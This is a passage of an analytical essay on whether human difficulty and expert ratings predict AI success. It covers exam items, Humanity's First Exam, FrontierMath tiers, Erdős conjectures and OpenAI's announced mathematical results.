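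Those averages combine topics with very different results. Mosolova and Seddah gave five French speakers the same questions from the models' six best and six worst topics. On the worst topics, the people outscored the models. The people's scores also fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near chance at every level. They infer that how hard a question is for a model depends less on the question's level than on whether the model has learned the topic.

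That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Mosolova and Seddah chose the topics because models scored low on them, and guessing alone gets about 25%, so the models' scores had little room to vary by level. Human scores weren't limited in this way, because the topics weren't chosen for low human scores. Five people is also a very small sample, as Mosolova and Seddah acknowledge, and they left out the closed commercial models, which include the strongest ones.

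### Questions that almost anyone can answer

Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI differ most strikingly on easy questions that a strong model gets wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected such questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They started from questions that some model had failed, and kept those that were simple, familiar from everyday life and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. They built each one into a family of four related questions, 544 in all. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

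The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time across a family, those five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

For the top five models, this drop is about what chance alone would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get four out of four about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). At 96%, it would do so about 85% of the time. If the models had repeatedly failed the same few families, the four-out-of-four rate would have stayed close to 97%. Kelly and colleagues also report that all five models succeeded at least once in every family.

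If a model gets the mugs wrong on Monday and right on Tuesday, knowing more about mugs won't help an expert predict which day it will fail. The best an expert can do is forecast 97% and accept being wrong now and then.

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, so an expert could at least predict lower accuracy on questions about pictures.

### Can people foresee the exceptions?

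The evidence so far shows only what someone could predict by using human difficulty as a guide. People's actual predictions might be better when they think about the AI itself, because they can also use what they have seen it get right and wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one AI answer to the next. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests and covered subjects from law to arithmetic. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements from people recruited online.

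For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how the AI answered one didn't change anyone's prediction about the other. For example, people didn't change their predictions about arithmetic after seeing a right answer about a television comedy. People seem to react more to failures than to successes. A statistical model fitted to the survey estimated a 46% chance that they would revise a prediction after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. The estimates also suggest that people doubt the AI on a difficult question if it fails an easy one, but hardly change their prediction if it gets the easy one right.

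It is reasonable to expect a person who solves one problem to solve easier or similar ones, but AI sometimes fails to. Llama-2 70B, one of Meta's models, correctly calculated from income and spending figures how much of each extra dollar a household would spend. People who saw this became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also correctly tracked which footballers had swapped positions with each other in one puzzle, then failed an almost identical one.

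To measure how far such expectations match the results, Vafa and colleagues used the score

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and b is the chance that a person gave it. If someone said 80%, the score is 0.8 when the model is right and 0.2 × α when it is wrong. The weight α reflects how costly a wrong answer is. With α at 1, it makes sense to use the model whenever b is above 50%. With α at 99, as might suit a medical question, b has to be above 99%. The researchers then divided the total by its maximum, so that 1 means perfect foresight.

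Of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at the 50% setting, with 0.569, and worst at the 99% setting, with 0.379, where almost all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong. The authors conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. This is plausible, since a stronger model is more likely to get the first question right and so raise people's expectations for the second. But GPT-4's score at the 99% setting was only slightly lower than those of the small models, which were between 0.384 and 0.392. These scores mean that people would have given each model, strong or weak, roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed.

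Another reason for caution is that these expectations came from the statistical model, which was used in place of people for random pairs of questions. The participants also never learned which AI they were judging and saw only one of its answers, so they knew far less about it than a physician who has used the same AI every day for a year.

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) set a task closer to real forecasting. Carlini, a computer scientist, had the impression that most people who make confident claims about the abilities and limits of language models don't know what current models can do. So Carlini made an online game in which players see a question and give the probability that GPT-4 answered it correctly. The questions include playing Wordle, making words from a set of letters and drawing "hello" with typed characters.

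Games like this can penalize overconfidence heavily. One results page on Carlini's site shows a score of 6.908 for a question on the populations of US states, which matches the logarithmic penalty for giving the actual outcome a one in a thousand chance. The penalty for a 50% forecast would have been 0.693. Carlini warns that the answers are those of GPT-4 as OpenAI launched it, and that later models probably behave quite differently. Anyone can play, so the results don't measure how well specialists predict.

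Very few studies have tested how well experts predict which problems AI will solve. It is hard to find any in which physicians, programmers, teachers or scientists estimated a named model's chance of success on each of a long list of questions before seeing its answers. Payne and Wang made such a forecast for Problem 8 of First Proof, but it covers only that problem. Mathematicians have also sorted questions into tiers, which is a looser kind of prediction.

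Nobody seems to have tested whether physicians can predict which medical licensing questions AI will answer correctly, though the study would be inexpensive. The licensing data alone contain 667 questions whose difficulty for students is known. A few dozen physicians could give their forecasts, and a model could then answer all the questions in an afternoon. Physicians who expected the AI to struggle where medical students do would predict badly, since nearly every model solved 70% of the hardest third, but they might know not to expect that.

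### Why the two difficulties diverge

Students often find a medical question hard because it is about a disease or drug they have met only once, in a lecture. A language model has learned from far more medical text than anyone could read. This broader recall could explain why the correlation between human and AI difficulty is lowest on the medical exam, which depends heavily on knowledge, and highest on SAT mathematics, which depends more on working things out. The comparison covers only four exams, which also differ in many other ways, so it can't confirm this explanation.

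A model's recall depends on its training data. In the French quiz, the models did best on history and geography and worst on subjects such as music, films, celebrities and news. All 30 correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four correctly answered one about what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant, which a teenage fan would know at once. The models also did better on older events than on recent ones. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that older and more academic facts appear repeatedly in encyclopedias and teaching materials. In a small trial, two of the models improved when they could search the web, which supports the idea that they lacked the facts.

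Familiarity is also one reason why difficulty for people and difficulty for AI agree as much as they do. In the Dutch puzzles, both people and models found common words more easily. The answer's frequency in Dutch news correlated at .34 with human success and .45 with the models' success.

A less flattering explanation is contamination, which means that the training data contained the test questions or texts that give away the answers. A question that a model has already seen can be easy for it, however hard it is for people. The makers of the Dutch puzzles took their clues from Wikipedia pages and rewrote them. As a check, they gave a simple word-matching program the original descriptions for 2,087 possible answers, and it solved 69.0% of the puzzles, compared with 61.0% for the best person. So a model that remembered Wikipedia well could solve many of the puzzles. But learning from Wikipedia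 can't be enough, because no open-weight model reached 40%, and most of them have presumably learned from it. Contamination could also have helped with the SAT items and the physics problems, since old exam questions and textbook problems circulate widely.

Models are also more persistent than people, and because they are fast, persisting takes them little time. When GPT-5.6 Sol could reason at length before answering, its score on the Dutch puzzles rose from 69.9% to 88.8%. The person who did best on the full set had 79 answers marked wrong, 47 of which were blank. The participants were volunteers, and some of them might well have found more words with more time or a reason to keep going. But persistence doesn't explain everything. Reasoning removed about half of Sol's errors on the puzzles that all three people got wrong and a larger share on the easier ones, so its benefit wasn't specific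 to puzzles that people find hard.

Persistence should help most when an answer is hard to find and easy to check. Unscrambling a 16-letter anagram may take a person an hour, but anyone can check the answer in seconds. A machine that tries thousands of candidates should therefore do well on exactly the items that people call hard. The evidence for this is indirect. In a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people judged whether models' answers were right, and they caught the wrong ones reliably enough only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams. This shows which answers people can check easily, but not that models benefit from easy checking. The GPT models of the time still failed some very easy anagrams.

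Weak visual perception is the best-supported explanation for AI's failures on easy questions. It shows up in the physics problems, with a model from 2025, and in Humanity's First Exam, with the best models of November 2026. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text and symbols. This makes sense if the model has misread the picture, because reasoning longer doesn't correct the misreading. People see with almost no effort, so they don't count seeing as part of a problem's difficulty. The textbook authors presumably had no reason to mark a problem as harder because it came with a graph.

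Some of the apparent divergence between what people and AI find hard comes from how people choose the test questions. Many AI tests keep only questions that current models fail. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When AI Flunks Humanity's Hardest Test*, the exam's organisers tried each question on leading models and discarded those the models could already answer.

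Suppose a test builder starts with 2,000 questions. Half are easy for people, and a model gets 98% of those right. The other half are hard for people, and the model gets 60% right. Human difficulty is a good guide to AI difficulty here. The builder runs the model once and keeps only the 420 questions it fails, of which 20 are easy and 400 are hard. If the failures were random, the same model would get about 62% of the 420 right on a second run, up from zero, without having improved. And if the builder publishes only the 20 easy questions, the model will appear to fail easy questions routinely, although it fails only one in fifty of them.

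Models fail some questions consistently rather than at random. At the start of 2025, GPT-4o scored about 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored about 8%, so the models must have repeated most of their failures. On Humanity's First Exam, the best models' errors look much more like chance. Because of how the questions were selected, neither exam can show how common such failures are among questions in general. A specialist who knows AI mainly through such tests sees a disproportionate number of failures, while someone who read OpenAI's list of 377 solved problems saw none, because the list left them out.

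The remedy is to choose the questions without looking at what models can do. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which presents 2,876 visual questions, argues that a test of human-level perception should establish, independently of how models perform, that people can solve its questions. The student exams come close to this for text, because their publishers chose the items to suit students. On those exams, most models failed no more than 1.3% of the items that students found easiest.

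## Did mathematicians' difficulty tiers predict AI scores?

Mathematicians rated the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of hard mathematics, when AI could still solve almost none of them, which makes the test a rare chance to check specialists' judgement. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of the problems. By September 2026, a model had solved all but one of the private problems in the hardest tier. The ratings put the problems in roughly the right order of difficulty for the models of 2024 and 2025. The differences in scores between tiers then shrank, and AI solved the problems much sooner than leading mathematicians had expected.

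### How the problems got their ratings

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check, such as a large whole number or a matrix (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). The chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics was supposed to be less than 1%.

Each problem's author submitted a full solution and three estimates of difficulty, according to *FrontierMath*, a history of the test on systems-analysis.ru. Background ran from 1 (high-school mathematics) to 5 (the knowledge of active researchers). Creativity was the time a suitable expert would need to find the central idea, and execution was the further time needed to work out the answer. A second mathematician then reviewed the problem blind and checked the ratings. As with the Angoff method, the ratings were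 based on judgement rather than trials with real people.

Epoch's tiers combine the level of the mathematics with the time a person would need.

| Tier | Level | Intended time for a person | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced undergraduate or hard competition | Several hours for a strong mathematician | 20% of the first 300 |
| 2 | Graduate | A day or longer for a specialist | 40% of the first 300 |
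| 3 | Early research | Several days for a specialist or advanced doctoral student | 40% of the first 300 |
| 4 | Professional research | Several days to several weeks for a researcher | 50 more, added in 2025 |

Two problems can take a person equally long for different reasons. Suppose one needs research-level background, an hour to find the idea and ten hours of calculation, while the other needs only school mathematics, ten hours to find the idea and one hour of calculation. Both take a suitable expert 11 hours. A model that was trained on most of the mathematical literature and can run code might solve the first quickly and fail to solve the second.

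A problem's place in Tier 4 shows that a particular AI had failed to solve it, as well as that a mathematician thought it hard. Epoch offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. At a weekend meeting in Berkeley, the number theorist Ken Ono gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level problem, one that experts would recognise as an open question. The model solved it in about ten minutes. Thirty mathematicians found only ten problems that weekend that o4-mini couldn't solve.

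### What mathematicians expected

Epoch asked several winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to look at research-level problems from the original set. In November 2024 Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging" and thought that, in the near term, the only way to solve them without a real expert in the area was to pair "a semi-expert like a graduate student in a related field" with AI and other software. AI World also quotes Tao as predicting that the problems would "resist AIs for several years". Timothy Gowers said they "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve" and were outside Gowers's own area. Gowers's comments describe how hard the problems are for people and don't predict how AI would do.

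The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of a 180-problem version. o3 could have earned that score mostly on problems easier than the research-level ones Tao had seen, so the result doesn't by itself refute his prediction. Later results are harder to reconcile with his "several years". In July 2026, 20 months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89% on Tiers 1 to 3. If Tier 3 still made up about 40% of those problems, Sol must have solved at least 72% of Tier 3, even if all its failures were in that tier.

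AI models solved nearly all of Tier 4 faster, in 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems, by o4-mini. Bartosz Naskręcki, who helped write the tier, told Research in Poland (2025) that even a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month to devise an approach to a problem like these, and that probably nobody in the world could solve all 50. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn, and GPT-5.4 later solved one of Naskręcki's problems in one of ten extra runs. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems that remained by then. The announcement quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch on the "end of one era, start of another" and declares the tier saturated.

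Naskręcki's estimate of a month was for human solvers. Some mathematicians did predict when AI would reach certain abilities, but for research as a whole. In interviews that Epoch AI published around the time of the launch, Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so", and Tao did not expect it to do research unassisted within three or four years. A high score on problems with known answers doesn't show whether either forecast is right.

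### Whether the tiers got the order right

Early results fitted the tiers well. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, reported around the start of 2025 that about 40% of the problems models had solved were from Tier 1, 50% from Tier 2 and 10% from Tier 3. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes the figures. The test then consisted of 25% Tier 1, 50% Tier 2 and 25% Tier 3 problems, so models had solved Tier 1 problems at about four times the rate of Tier 3 problems.

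OpenAI and Epoch reported different results for the next model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model, set to high reasoning effort and allowed to run code, solved more than 32% of the problems on the first attempt and more than 28% of those in Tier 3. Those figures imply a success rate of about a third on Tiers 1 and 2, hardly better than on Tier 3. When Epoch ran the model itself, it solved 11% of the problems, and at medium effort its solve rate was much higher on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025 by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), compares the two reports.

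Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different set of problems. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that performance from the model, and said OpenAI had let it reason for far longer than ordinary users could. If so, both reports could be accurate. Extra reasoning time may help most on problems that take a long time to execute. The higher tiers have more of these problems, so the extra time may also narrow the differences between tiers. Nobody outside the two organisations could check, because most of the problems are private.

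In October 2025, models in general still solved a larger share of the problems in lower tiers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved by at least one model. Epoch grouped its runs into six sets, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved in at least two sets. Models from different developers mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5 also failed all 132 of its attempts at each of ten problems. So the problems had a fairly stable order of difficulty for AI, and the tiers partly matched it.

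Comparing Tier 4 with Tiers 1 to 3 shows how that changed. The scores come from several reports, including Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last column divides the odds of solving a problem in Tiers 1 to 3 by the odds for Tier 4.

| Model | Version of the test | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Ratio of odds |
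|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | original | 19% | 6.3% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | original | 29% | 10% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 50% | 38% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | corrected | 89% | 83% | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 87% | 87.8% | 0.9 |

Scores on different tiers must converge as they approach 100%, so it is useful to compare odds. In the item response model, a fixed difference in difficulty gives a fixed ratio of odds, regardless of the solver's ability. If the ratio had stayed at 3.5, Sol's 89% on the lower tiers would have implied about 70% on Tier 4, but it scored 83%. Fable 5 showed no gap between the lower tiers and Tier 4. The corrected Tier 4 has only 41 problems, so the difference between 70% and 83% is just five problems and the exact ratios mean little, but the drop from 3.5 is large.

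Selection probably explains part of it, because problems kept because o4-mini failed them should be hardest for o4-mini and other models of its time. Leaked answers are a less likely cause, although OpenAI funded the test and has access to many of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the others, but the difference is not statistically significant with so few problems.

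### The individual ratings

A tier is a crude summary, and FrontierMath's separate ratings of background, creativity and execution might have predicted AI success better. Epoch AI has apparently not compared those ratings with AI results, though it has compared difficulty ratings of individual problems with AI results for school competitions such as the IMO. The closest comparison is a small contest that Epoch held at MIT in 2025. About 40 strong mathematics students and experts, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, and o4-mini solved five problems, or 22%.

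Eight of the 23 problems had a background rating of undergraduate level or below. The model solved about half of these, and the teams also averaged about half. The model can therefore have solved only one or so of the other 15, which counts somewhat against the idea that its wide reading lets it handle problems that need advanced background. But the eight were probably also easier in other ways, since the problems chosen to be accessible to undergraduates came from Tiers 1 and 2.

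The problems that people solved were a better guide to o4-mini's successes than the student exams might suggest. Between them, the human teams solved eight of the 23 problems, and those eight included all five that o4-mini solved. Five problems chosen at random would all be among those eight about once in 600 times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five.

The contest also showed how much problems in the same tier can differ in difficulty. Epoch reweighted o4-mini's contest results to match the full test's mix of tiers, which gave an expected score of about 37%, but its actual score on the full test was 19%. Epoch suspects that the contest's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than others with the same labels.

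### Faulty problems

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the test after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These changes affected 43% of the problems in the lower tiers and 38% of those in Tier 4, so errors were not concentrated in the hardest problems.

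The mathematicians had expected far fewer errors. At launch, Epoch estimated that about 1 problem in 20 had an error, based on second reviews of a random sample of 35 problems. Two of the 35 had wrong answers, which seems to be the source of the estimate. Reviewers also found missing assumptions in six cases. Counting those could have raised the estimate to 8 in 35, or 23%, which would still have been too low but a clear warning.

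The first public example on Epoch's site also contained a formula that made no sense. Nobody reported it for four months, until a former IMO medallist spotted it in five minutes. The problem's author replied that models had apparently inferred the intended meaning. Models can therefore sometimes solve a flawed problem, but if the answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure.

In October 2025 Epoch guessed that repeated runs of all existing models would solve at most 70% of Tiers 1 to 3. It allowed 10% for faulty problems and concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for those models. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. Faulty problems could therefore account for most or all of the 30% that Epoch guessed would go unsolved, depending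 on how many faulty problems the models had solved anyway.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly the same. This makes progress over the period hard to measure, because the rise on Tiers 1 to 3 from 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro to 89% for Sol reflects both a better model and a better answer key. The answer key can't explain all of the progress, since Tier 4 scores kept rising after the audit, from 83% for Sol to 97.6% for Astra on the same corrected problems.

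### Routes that nobody rated

FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the point without solving the problem the way its author intended. To take a much easier example, an author might ask for the sum of the first million odd numbers and expect the solver to prove a general formula. But the sums of the first one, two, three and four odd numbers are 1, 4, 9 and 16, and anyone who notices that these are squares can answer 1,000,000,000,000 without proving anything. The question still passes the 1% rule, because nobody would guess that number by luck. A creativity rating based on finding the proof would be far too high for this solver.

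Glazer thought that most of the early Tier 3 "solutions", and many in Tier 2, came from such shortcuts. Epoch AI later asked fourteen mathematicians to read the full reasoning behind 29 of o3-mini's attempts, 13 of them correct. In a substantial minority of the correct attempts, the model had skipped some of the intended reasoning. In one, it made a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. But it solved most of the 13 without any shortcut. OpenAI supplied the 29 attempts from a larger set, so these proportions may not be typical.

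One contributor, commenting on the medallist's essay, said the problems vary greatly in how easy their answers are to guess. This contributor had treated the rule against guessing as critical. Another, Daniel Litt, had written that he didn't fully take it in. If some contributors guarded against shortcuts and others didn't, two problems with the same ratings could differ greatly in difficulty for a model that is good at spotting patterns.

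Scores on answer-only problems also gave a poor idea of what else a model could do. When o3 scored 25%, Glazer expected it to "crush the IMO", where contestants must write proofs. The medallist then tried o3-mini, which had a similar score in OpenAI's tests, and couldn't get it to solve any recent IMO problem. A few months later, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO, though the public version scored only 29% on Tiers 1 to 3. The models and test conditions differed, but models with nearly equal scores evidently had very different abilities to write proofs.

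Models sometimes solve a problem by a valid route that its author didn't expect. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint, and their estimate of the work involved may have been accurate for anyone else who didn't know about it.

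## Did expert ratings predict which open problems AI solved?

Experts rating an open problem have to guess how hard it will be to solve without having seen a solution, whereas the mathematicians who rated FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 4 already knew how to solve their problems. The obvious clues are how important the problem is and how many people have tried and failed to solve it. Until the middle of 2026, these clues predicted fairly well which problems AI would solve, because most of those it solved were minor or neglected. By the autumn, AI was solving famous problems about as often as lesser-known ones, and in November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

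### Ratings made before any solution existed

In early 2026 Epoch AI published the first 14 problems of FrontierMath: Open Problems, which professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A solution must be something a computer program can check, such as a polynomial with a stated property. Epoch AI called the set "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems, because the ratings were on record before anyone had solved them.

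Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four levels of significance, mostly by who would care about a solution. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A "solid result" is one that a strong researcher would be happy to produce routinely. A "major advance" is one whose outline the typical number theorist or graph theorist would make time to understand. A "breakthrough" would interest mathematicians in every field and could rank among the year's best results.

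These levels measure importance rather than difficulty, but the contributors also gave three estimates that come closer to difficulty. They estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried the problem, with answers from 2–4 up to 50–100. They guessed how long the person best placed to solve it would need to work full time to have a 50% chance of success, with answers from 1–4 weeks up to 3–10 years. They also estimated the chance that the problem was solvable as stated. Epoch aimed for at least 80%, though contributors were often very unsure of their figures. Epoch later guessed that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the checking programs could accept, so an AI may fail on a problem because no such solution exists.

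The contributors warned that the time guesses were "quite possibly, no better than noise". Epoch kept them because the range was so wide that even a noisy guess might separate a month's work from a decade's.

Two problems with the same estimated solving time could also differ enormously in difficulty for an AI, because a person may spend much of that time working out what to prove. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto and one of the set's three editors, has written that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them" (quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*). A lemma is an intermediate result on the way to a proof. Litt was describing research in general, but if a person would spend most of three years finding the right lemma, a model that has read it in another field could skip most of that time.

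Three problems from the set show AI solving, or helping to solve, one at each of the lower three levels.

| Problem | Level | Solved | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey-style problem on hypergraphs | Moderately interesting | Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted by Kevin Barreto and Liam Price |
| The 2-adic absolute Galois group | Solid result | July 2026 | David Turturean, mainly using GPT-5.6 Pro |
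| Polynomial for the Mathieu group M23 | Major advance | August 2026 | A team of people working with AI |

AI solved the three problems in order of significance, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The first success, at the lowest level, is even weaker evidence that the ratings were predictive. *Moderately Interesting*, a post on the personal blog extrasmall0, counted 15 problems at that point, four of them at that level, so a random pick would have come from it 27% of the time.

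The table is also incomplete. In its log of changes to the set, Epoch AI provisionally credits AI with another solution from August, a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places), but gives no level for it. In September Epoch also relabelled several unnamed problems as solved by "human + AI". It had at first credited the M23 solution to people, because one of the team said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. Epoch now suggests that anyone who needs a simple split count such cases as AI solutions.

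M23 is the most awkward case for the experts. Epoch wrote in the original announcement that finding the polynomial was "beyond the reach of any known technique", but the team found it some months later. The set also includes a problem that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a major question in topology. GeekRadar reported in December 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture. If true, that result would surely meet Epoch's description of a breakthrough.

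Epoch has also changed its assessment of some problems after AI solved them. In March it removed one that had an AI-generated solution because it decided that no solution would be worth publishing in its own right. In July it removed the hypergraph problem from the table, saying that "in hindsight" it was not notable enough. Epoch may well have been right both times. But if organisers revisit ratings mainly after AI solves a problem, solved problems will tend to lose their status while unsolved ones keep it. The surviving ratings will then seem to have predicted AI's failures better than they did.

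### Bloom's hardest Erdős problems

In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, went through the 652 problems then open and picked those that seemed the most difficult and interesting. He included only problems whose solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The resulting test has 68 conjectures, covering 65 of the problems.

In the first run, each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models resolved none. (Astra also disproved a third, but at $405 this was over budget and didn't count.)

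The zeros don't prove that Bloom chose well. In May, the Google DeepMind agent resolved only 2.5% (9 of 353) of a set of open Erdős problems that nobody had selected for difficulty. A model with that chance of solving each of Bloom's conjectures would fail all 68 about 17% of the time. A fair test would run the same model on the 587 problems that Bloom left out, but Adamczewski and Bloom don't report such a test.

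They did give Astra many more attempts, some with bigger budgets, and these show how unevenly difficult the chosen problems were for it.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

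Bloom had put all 68 conjectures in a single class, but Astra solved two of them every time and failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others.

Problem 74 is about graphs, which are points joined by lines. Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose two colours are enough for any finite piece of a graph once you delete a very small number of its lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph might still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the piece. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the argument as elementary, and the cheapest attempt took five hours.

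There seemed to be much stronger evidence that Problem 1 was hard. It dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by finding a construction that gets below any such fraction.

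These five solutions soon understated what AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anybody, with or without AI, but OpenAI's October release accounts for many of them. At least 12 conjectures that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve were therefore solved within about two months of the test's creation, which makes those failures poor evidence of what its successors could do.

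### Problems that somebody has already solved

If a person has already solved a research problem with a short proof, experts have a very good clue that an AI will solve it too. The second batch of First Proof produced the reversals described earlier. The third batch consisted of ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) ran five AI systems for 24 hours each at the start of October, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers.

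ProofCouncil, a system that makes many calls to GPT-6 Astra, got nine problems right for $1,888. Astra alone got seven right for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, got none right and cost about $2,000. Each problem was solved correctly by at least one system, leaving aside faults of citation and exposition.

Astra solved 70% of the First Proof problems at under $4 each, but 3% of Bloom's conjectures with up to $300 to spend on each. Some of the gap comes from the rules, since a Bloom conjecture needs a full Lean proof and First Proof accepts ordinary mathematical prose. Astra was also still a pre-release version when it attempted Bloom's set. But the gap is far larger than any between Epoch's tiers, which suggests that the length of a known proof predicts whether AI will solve a problem much better than an expert's impression of an unsolved one. Forecasters would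 most want to know the proof's length for open problems, which have no known proof.

ProofCouncil failed on only one of the ten problems and the Kimi system solved none, so there was little variation within the batch for experts to predict.

### Announced successes without the failures

Most evidence about AI and open problems comes from announcements by AI companies. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao as saying, in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, that "successes are announced and failures are not". Without the failures, we can't calculate a success rate to compare with expert ratings.

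A list of solved problems doesn't show whether experts' difficulty ratings were right unless it also says how many problems of each rating were tried. Suppose a company announces that it solved ten problems experts had rated hard and ten they had rated easy. If it tried 200 hard problems and 20 easy ones, it solved 5% of the hard ones and 50% of the easy ones, so the experts were right. If it tried 20 hard problems and 200 easy ones, the percentages are reversed and the experts were badly wrong. A company that wants attention also has reason to spend more on famous problems, which would fill its list with them even if they were harder.

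In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

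In October OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems and arranged the results in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). (Other counts of the release give 377.) That is a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%, which makes the rate for full solutions about 6%. It contrasts the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate differed fivefold between the two announcements, so it clearly depends a great deal on which problems the model is given.

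The release also allows a rough check on whether the most important problems were harder for the AI. According to Leech and colleagues, the solved problems include 90 from a list of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. OpenAI can't have tried more than 500 problems from that list, so it solved at least 18% of those it tried. It solved at most 282 out of 3,500 of the other problems, or about 8%. So it solved the supposedly top problems at least twice as often as the rest.

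This evidence is weaker than it looks, because AI systems rather than mathematicians chose the top 500, and OpenAI may have put more effort into the famous problems. OpenAI says that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but that the quasi-Riemann result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the quasi-Riemann result used far more computing. A proper test would need expert ratings for all 4,000 problems, including those the AI failed to solve, and a similar amount of computing for each.

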